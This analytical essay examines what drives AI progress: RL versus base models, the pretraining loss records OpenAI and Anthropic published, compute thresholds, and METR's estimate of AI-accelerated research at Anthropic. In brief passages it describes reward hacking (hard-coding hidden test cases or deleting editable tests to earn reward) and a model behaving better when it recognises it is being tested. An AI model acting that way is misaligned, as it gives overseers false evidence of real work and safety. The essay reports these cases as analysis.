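Yue and colleagues started the best-known version of this dispute in 2025. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, using pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models often solved more problems when given many. This suggests that training made solutions the base models could already find more frequent, but lost some rare ones.

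For example, suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B. Its average score on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But given 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

The main reply was that the training had been too short. ProRL, also from 2025, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. It reported that the model found new solution strategies and that long training could increase the range of problems the model solved.

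Cheng and colleagues found both effects in one set of experiments. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step. On mathematics, the trained models usually did better than the base models with one attempt and worse with 1,024, which matches the result from Yue and colleagues. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, training raised the Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

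The team also looked at how the Qwen model solved 240 problems, 16 times each, before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same problem. In one coding problem, the base model compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 answers after training used a faster binary search.

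This doesn't prove that the strategies were new. If the base model uses a strategy in 2% of its answers, there is a 72% chance that a sample of 16 answers won't include it. The researchers also prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that training can widen or narrow the range of problems the model solves just by changing how often it picks strategies it already has.

The distinction may matter less than it seems for measuring progress. A method that works once in 10,000 attempts is useless to most people, so training that makes it work half the time adds something valuable. The distinction matters more for predicting how far reinforcement learning can go without a better base model. Chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggest that the base model stays important. The models were pretrained on human games and then improved through reinforcement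 learning, and more pretraining kept raising the share of problems they could solve when given many attempts.

None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a frontier lab. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, a tenth as many as ProRL, and Khatri and colleagues trained for 7,400. With long enough training, a model can build on strategies it learned earlier in the same run, so short experiments may miss abilities that appear only after a model has done this many times.

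### Where the method runs short

No program can run tests on an essay or a business plan. A lab can have another model grade such work, but graders make mistakes and take compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the trade-off for a fixed amount of compute. A single score at the end of an attempt takes little compute but gives the model little to learn from. Rules that award partial credit give more frequent feedback. Learned graders can judge each step, but they use compute that could have gone to more attempts.

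Even a checkable task can have a faulty reward. In the calendar environment, a model that guessed the three hidden dates could write code that handles only those dates. If the tests were stored where the model could edit them, it could delete them. Either trick would earn a reward of 1, so the optimiser would reinforce it just as it would a real fix. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that heavy training on one badly designed reward can give a model a general habit of chasing scores, and links faulty environments to some recent cases of misbehaviour. This is one reason Kaplan doesn't want limits on pretraining loss to push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

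Gains also don't reliably carry over to other subjects. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same mathematics training changed the Qwen and Gemma models' scores in opposite directions on many other tasks. A lab that wants a model to be good at accounting may therefore need accounting environments, and has to keep replacing them as the model masters them.

In May 2025, Redwood Research thought that the number of useful environments limited reinforcement learning more than compute did. How quickly labs can add environments depends on how many experts they can hire if each one is written by hand, but on compute if models can write them. DeepSeek generated the 1,800 environments for V3.2 automatically, but it chose tasks that are hard to solve and easy to check, so this doesn't ease the shortage for other kinds of work.

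## What do the labs' own records of pretraining loss show?

Pretraining loss reflects the combined effect of architecture, data and compute on a base model, but not any gains from reinforcement learning. Labs that keep their models closed rarely publish it, but OpenAI did on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic did on 4 December. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. Neither company published the training compute behind each model, so the figures show that pretraining improved but not why.

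### OpenAI's record

Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) and 机器之心 give some of the values to three decimal places:

| Model | Date | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
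| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Raschka explains that the chart uses natural logarithms, so GPT-4's perplexity is $e^{0.913}=2.49$ and GPT-6.2 Astra's is $e^{0.761}=2.14$. This means GPT-4 assigned the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47%.

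OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved for almost three years. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4. GPT-4.5 was the exception because it was larger, and the loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

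Cotra and Denain's analysis for the evaluator METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), fits the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10. At the later rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. The fit leaves out the internal model, and including it would have made the recent fall look steeper.

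Pachocki also reports, according to 自由時報, that important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss was below 0.8, and that models began to make breakthroughs on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. OpenAI linked these abilities to loss levels afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, says nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

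### Six explanations for the break

Several things could have made the loss fall faster, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| New algorithms | Lower loss at the same training compute, on all kinds of text |
| More compute | Lower loss, in line with the old scaling law |
| Better or more code-heavy data | A larger fall on the kinds of text that the new data covers |
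| AI help with research | A speed-up that keeps growing and appears at every lab with strong AI agents |
| Measurement artefact | No break on other test texts, or when loss is counted per character |
| Recovery from a stall | A fast fall that ends once OpenAI has caught up, and a smaller break at labs that did not stall |

A plot of loss against training compute would distinguish the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms. If OpenAI had only used more compute, the new models would lie further along the old curve, while better algorithms would put them below it. Raschka would like to see this plot, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

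Under the 2020 scaling law, cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 through compute alone would take about 30 times as much compute. That law describes web text, so it is only a rough guide for code. It also predicts that the loss curve slowly flattens when compute grows steadily, because each further drop of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute. A sudden steepening therefore needs a jump in compute or a change in something else.

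Pachocki attributes OpenAI's 2026 progress mainly to long-term research and compute, and says the automation of research by AI has played a smaller part so far. This is a company's account of itself, but he had little reason to play automation down, since he wants limits on AI development because he expects AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps as soon as 2027. Outsiders have difficulty checking such accounts even when they have access to a lab. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

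### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes partly from how the company measured it. The test text is code, and developers have put more and more code into their training data. A model that trains on more code will predict code better, even if it hasn't improved at anything else. thezvi doubts that this explains the curve but accepts that it could, and notes that OpenAI admits the set of test code is small.

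Ivanov tested this objection on open-weight models. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models, which had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, on code, web pages and a mixture of other text. All the test text was newer than the models' training data. A model that scored well on one kind of text usually scored well on the others, and the relation between loss and capability was nearly the same whichever kind he used.

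This makes Ord's objection less likely to explain the whole break, but doesn't rule it out. Ivanov compared models from many developers but none from OpenAI, which could still have added a lot of code to its training data in early 2026. OpenAI's test text also comes from a single codebase, so training on more code in the same style would lower the loss on that text in particular. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the loss of the same 13 models on ordinary prose.

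The other possible artefact is the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, and the model has to predict more text with each one. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 would be equivalent to 0.961 per new token, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 6% instead of 1%.

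A correction of that size would add roughly 0.017 a year to the earlier rate of improvement and lower METR's ratio from about seven to about four. So the tokenizer may exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but it can't have produced the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

### Was OpenAI catching up?

The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem in early 2026. The fix would have let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and use chips that it had been unable to put to work on larger runs.

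OpenAI has not confirmed that it had such a failure. gw calls it "basically common knowledge" and links to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. The other evidence is a remark from around March 2026 by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That fits a recovery, but it also fits two years of research without a failure.

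OpenAI would have had time for at least one larger run after Spud, or several that overlapped. gw puts five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a very large training run usually takes three to four months by outside estimates. gw doesn't claim to be certain of the account, but considers it the null hypothesis against which other explanations should be tested, and criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving it out.

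The recovery account explains when the gains arrived more than what produced them. Two years of research could include new layers, better optimisers and better data, and the unused chips would count as more compute. But the timing matters a lot for extrapolating the trend. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.225 in about four years, or 0.056 a year. If 2026 was mostly a catch-up, this average is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying pace than the rate since February, which is almost three times as high at 0.156 a year.

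### Why benchmark scores did not speed up

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index shows a break in early 2026, although we might expect benchmark scores to improve much faster if base models suddenly did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on this puzzle.

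The note's explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model can score higher on benchmarks by using long reasoning well, even if its base model stays the same. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so their scores reflect this skill, but pretraining loss does not. METR thinks the balance between this skill and the strength of the base model has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

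Suppose a lab's capability score rises by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, all 15 points come from better use of long reasoning. In the second, 10 come from a better base model and 5 from reasoning. The score rises in a straight line, but the pretraining loss is flat for a year and then drops sharply. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2024, when its capability scores began rising faster while its pretraining loss was almost flat.

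However, the explanation requires a coincidence, because gains from reasoning have to slow down at about the time that gains from pretraining speed up. This is plausible, since a company with limited chips and staff may move them from one to the other. But the benchmark scores would also follow a straight line if the break in the loss were partly an artefact. Testing the same models with a fixed, short limit on their output could distinguish the two explanations. If METR is right, a break should then appear in the scores. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less than its reports.

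### Anthropic's record

Kaplan replied to Pachocki with Anthropic's own curve, which goes back to the first Claude. 机器之心 lists the values, along with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index for the recent models:

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
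| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

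Anthropic's loss values are much lower than OpenAI's, but the two companies used different test data. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's models predict text better, and only the shapes of the curves are worth comparing.

机器之心 says Anthropic's loss curve turned sharply downwards in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then at a rate of 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the internal model of November. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR adds that part of the difference may be because OpenAI's loss was flat for a period before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

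This supports the recovery account. If new algorithms known across the industry, or AI help with research, had caused OpenAI's break, Anthropic should have had a similar one. But a breakthrough that OpenAI kept to itself would also explain the difference, and a comparison of so few models can't rule out much.

Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August, before it had released one at that level. A curve plotted by release date therefore reflects both the pace of research and decisions about when to release, and a few delayed models can make steady progress look like a sudden break in the trend.

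Anthropic's figures add to the evidence that benchmark scores can rise without much improvement in pretraining. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by less than 1%, while the capability score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell by more than five times as much, but the score rose by about the same amount.

### What Kaplan means by algorithmic progress

Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years, so pretraining loss is now a much better indicator of a model's abilities than training compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP each. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, adds that many used far less and that outsiders have tended to overestimate the compute. Laws in California and New York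 set the threshold for their frontier-model rules at $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a leading model can fall below it.

This disclosure is valuable because outsiders usually have to guess at training compute. But $10^{26}$ FLOP is still a lot of training, enough for a model with 200 billion active parameters to process about 83 trillion tokens, and the figure is only an upper limit. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had used $10^{25}$ FLOP, Anthropic could have increased its compute almost tenfold and stayed below the limit. Under the 2020 scaling law, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 11%, and Anthropic's loss fell by 15% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Kaplan can see the compute for every model and may well be right, but the published numbers don't prove the claim.

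Kaplan also uses "algorithmic" broadly. He contrasts it with the compute of a single training run, so it can include better data as well as better architectures and optimisers. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The FLOP count of a training run leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text, as it does with distillation, so the gain looks more purely algorithmic than it was.

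### Kaplan's objections to loss as a yardstick

Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits for pretraining loss and to go below each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for such limits, partly because it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

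The measure is also easy to distort. Labs normally make smaller updates towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A lab near the limit could change this schedule, add a second training goal or switch to text diffusion. According to Kaplan, such changes can make the loss look worse without making the model weaker after reinforcement learning. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other model.

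A lab could distort its pretraining loss with almost no harm to its business, since customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its benchmark scores, it would have to sell a worse product or cheat in ways that auditors could more easily detect. The existing loss curves are also hard to interpret, because a lab that changed its schedule or its mix of training goals for ordinary reasons would have moved its loss by an amount that outsiders can't estimate.

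Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks would be more dangerous. His early evidence is a test in which Anthropic gave four models the same post-training and scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. Lorica mentions another problem that Anthropic raises, that labs could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

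Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including capability indices and how much AI speeds up AI research. His objections are about using loss to set limits, and most of them don't make it less useful for studying the past. The exception is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which is a problem for both purposes.

### Which sources of progress can the records identify?

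Reinforcement learning is the easiest change to detect, because it raises capability scores without changing pretraining loss. In Ivanov's comparison of open models, such gains came to 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index. That figure also includes gains from longer reasoning and better fine-tuning examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Architecture and data both affect the loss, so a single loss curve isn't enough to separate their effects. News reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers more than once. If so, that may have contributed to the fall in loss, but no figure in OpenAI's record would show it.

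Better use of hardware lets a lab do more training on the same chips, so in a loss curve it looks the same as buying more chips. Run stability might be the most important cause if OpenAI did spend two years failing to scale up, but nobody outside the company knows whether those runs crashed, diverged or simply gave disappointing results.

If OpenAI and Anthropic published the training compute for each model they have already listed, that would show how much of the fall in loss came from compute and how much from everything else. To divide the rest between architecture and data, a lab would have to vary the two separately, as Patel and Han (2026) did with small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. No company has published such a test near frontier scale.

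## What does this imply for future gains in capability?

Each source of progress depends on something different, such as larger training runs, better text or a lucky discovery. Nobody has measured how much each source contributes at frontier scale, so a forecast has to consider them separately. The two big uncertainties are how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly, and whether AI could do enough of the research to make up for the slowdown.

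### What each source depends on

If most gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute also slows software progress. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months for a lab at the frontier, but every 13 months for one that kept its training runs at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Most of the progress at that fixed scale came from the switch to transformers, so without another discovery of that size it would be slower still. But much larger runs could make new methods worthwhile, so past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

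If better data is the main source of gains, labs can keep improving models without larger training runs, but only while they can find or make better examples. So far they have mostly collected examples of skills that people already have. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Experts are less useful once models surpass them. Labs then need models to think for a long time to produce better examples than any in their training data, which takes compute.

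Reinforcement learning gives a temporary boost while its share of training compute is rising. Suppose a lab's total training compute triples every year, and reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 30% of it in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows about 16-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that compute grows only threefold a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, used this argument to predict a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The length of tasks that models could complete was then growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. METR's November 2026 estimate was still about tenfold, so the slowdown had not yet begun. This source of gains also depends on new environments and reliable scoring, so it should last longest in subjects where software can check the answers.

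Progress that needs a new architecture is the hardest to predict, because the transformer is the only recent discovery of comparable importance. If such discoveries came at random, the chance of one in the next five years would be 28% at an average rate of one every 15 years, and 63% at one every five years. We can't tell from one example which rate is closer to the truth. A later discovery could also bring a bigger jump, since a method that gives a threefold gain today might give a 100-fold gain in much larger runs.

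Better chip use and fewer crashes can't drive progress for long, because no lab can use more than 100% of its chips.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how METR's time horizon depends on compute. The time horizon is the length of software task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. The model has two equations:

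$$Y=F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute and $A$ is software efficiency, so $AC$ is effective compute. $E$ is the compute that labs use for experiments. A larger $\lambda$ means additional experiments help more, and a larger $\beta$ means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster.

If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, software efficiency soon grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Since both compute and the time horizon grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, the team infers that the horizon is a power of effective compute. If labs also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, then

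$$\text{growth rate of } Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times\text{growth rate of compute}$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of extra effective compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the effect of the better software that more experiments produce. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon also halves.

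The team tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained at several sizes with nearly the same method. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and then slows. In this scenario, the slowdown delays the point at which models complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years for completing them 80% of the time, because models reach that milestone later and more of the progress towards it has to happen in the slow period.

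Compute growth may already have slowed. In the team's data, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon doubled about every 7 months. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Industry sales are only a rough guide to one lab's research compute. But if that compute also doubled every 9 months, the model would predict that the horizon doubles every 9 months too, whereas METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. Something else must have sped up progress, most likely reinforcement learning and AI's help with research.

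### If compute growth halves

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and software progress adds a further threefold gain each year, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, so halving the growth rate leaves one doubling, or twofold growth. The last column of the table shows how long it would take until models can handle tasks 20 times longer, such as a month of work instead of a day. It assumes that the length of the tasks they can handle doubles every 7 months before the slowdown.

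| Case | Compute per year | Software per year | Effective compute per year | Time to 20 times longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4-fold | 3-fold | 12-fold | 2.5 years |
| Compute growth halves, software holds | 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 3.5 years |
| Both growth rates halve | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 5 years |

The delay is one year if software progress stays at threefold a year, and two and a half years if it slows too. Software progress would have to rise to sixfold a year, about 1.6 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, to cancel the slowdown completely.

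### Could automated research replace compute growth?

AI systems that do research could improve AI software. Better software would make the systems more capable or let a lab run more of them, so the next improvement would come sooner. If progress kept speeding up this way without extra chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research, $r$. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$. If AI does all the research and its output grows in line with software efficiency, each doubling of total research takes 29% less time than the one before at $r=1.5$, and 19% more at $r=0.75$. Doublings get faster only if $r$ is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of that value.

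Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees two opposing errors in these estimates. They assume software progress of only threefold a year, and Ho's own guess of tenfold would raise $r$ several-fold. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from training larger models, which makes $r$ look too high. Progress also depends on compute for experiments, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Ho leans against an explosion because he expects these compute limits to be strong, but he gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. He adds that the limits may be weaker if progress comes from data, because AI might then improve itself by building better RL environments.

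Forethought considers whether a shortage of data could stop the process. One problem it identifies is that models learned about transformers from millions of tutorials and programs, not just from the 2017 paper. If AI invents a successor, no such material will exist, so the AI may work less well with its own invention than with the design it replaced. Another problem is that data becomes harder to improve once it is better than anything human experts can produce.

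Forethought argues that these problems would slow each step by a similar factor, so progress would still accelerate. If successive steps would have taken 10, 7 and 5 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 15, 10.5 and 7.5 months. But this depends on the factor staying the same. If it grew by half at each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, the steps would take about 15, 16 and 17 months, and progress would stop accelerating. That could happen if better-than-human examples became steadily harder to check.

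Forethought also expects AI researchers to find a learning method that needs no more data than a person does. It points out that learning methods carry over to new subjects better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered each game. But Sutskever and other critics say such a learning method is still missing, and nobody knows how hard it will be to find.

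Forethought concedes that scale-dependence is a more serious obstacle. If algorithmic progress were half as fast without larger training runs, $r$ would also halve, from an estimated 1.5 to 0.75. So both organisations think a lack of compute is more likely than a lack of data to prevent an explosion.

Phil Trammell raises a different limit in a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. A lab with millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

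### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on automated research comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

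METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

The estimate depends heavily on which models and methods the analysis uses. Other reasonable choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's released models alone could also reflect a single jump in April 2026, with no lasting change of pace. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, which suit reinforcement learning.

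Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters a great deal for forecasts, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind it because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

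Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research was more cautious than its private one. In August, it said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

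If METR is right, AI must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose compute and software used to contribute one unit of progress each. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three. If researchers' work and experiment compute matter equally for software, tripling software progress takes $3^2 = 9$ times as much work from researchers.

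Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives a range of 4 to 9. She raises her estimate for today to about 10 because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report about 12. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work accounted for two thirds of software progress instead of half, about five times as much would be enough.

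Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the result rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, since Anthropic sped up without faster growth in compute. The result also counts against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that experiment compute alone determines the pace of software progress. But he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later, and the result doesn't show how much software progress depends on training runs continuing to grow. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

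### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

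Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both accounts could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be keeping progress steady. The situation may also have changed within a few weeks. But the October account included measurements, and an executive has commercial reasons to describe progress as fast. The October account and METR's lower figure for all developers suggest that Anthropic's speed-up is not yet typical of the industry.

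### Has AI discovered better ways to train models?

The best documented public case is a small one, the nanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds, a speedup of about 31 times. By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents.

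METR classified the records by how original each idea was. Simple changes, such as tuning a setting or upgrading a library, and moderately difficult adaptations accounted for roughly 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. AI agents could therefore speed up such work a lot without inventing anything. A person came up with the Muon optimiser, a much more original idea that has since been used to train large models. The public history leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how many ideas the agents tried for each success.

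Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. A well-run lab could not get a similar gain on its main training run, where chips may already reach a fifth of their peak rate, so the test must start from slow code.

Anthropic's engineers also produce about eight times as much code as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. None of these results is a new architecture. METR found that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

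### Rules based on training compute

Laws in California and New York use a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. Software progress weakens any fixed threshold, because each year a lab can reach the same capability with less compute. A capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take about $10^{25}$ in two years if software progress is threefold a year, or $10^{24}$ if it is tenfold.

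If most gains are scale-dependent, a compute threshold stays useful for longer. At Forethought's 13-month doubling time for constant compute, the same capability would still need about $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP after two years. Forethought therefore thinks a hard limit on training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that there would be less need to restrict research too. It is more doubtful about letting training runs grow to $10^{32}$ FLOP while limiting algorithmic progress, because the best methods would become obvious at that scale.

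Compute thresholds are least effective if progress comes from data. A small model trained on a stronger model's output can stay far below the threshold, because the count leaves out the stronger model's compute.

Another option is to base rules on the speed of progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of capability gains, and Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. But speed is much harder to measure than FLOP. Even with months of access to internal data, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

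### Who can catch up?

A company with only a tenth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model in one year if software progress is tenfold a year, in about two years if it is threefold a year, and in about three and a half years if it doubles every 13 months. Ho uses this reasoning to explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less compute, probably with some help from distillation.

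The calculation assumes that the follower gets the same software improvements as the leader. Published architectures are the easiest to copy, as the spread of DeepSeek's sparse attention shows. Training data and environments are usually secret, but a follower can get part of their benefit by training on the leader's outputs. Gains that depend on scale are the hardest to copy, because the follower needs the chips as well as the method.

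Automated research would favour the leaders, because a company can use its strongest model internally before anyone else can. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored about 7 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, its best public one. That gap is roughly half a year of progress at the industry's pace since 2024. A follower that learns from public models would start behind, and the AI models doing its research would be weaker too.
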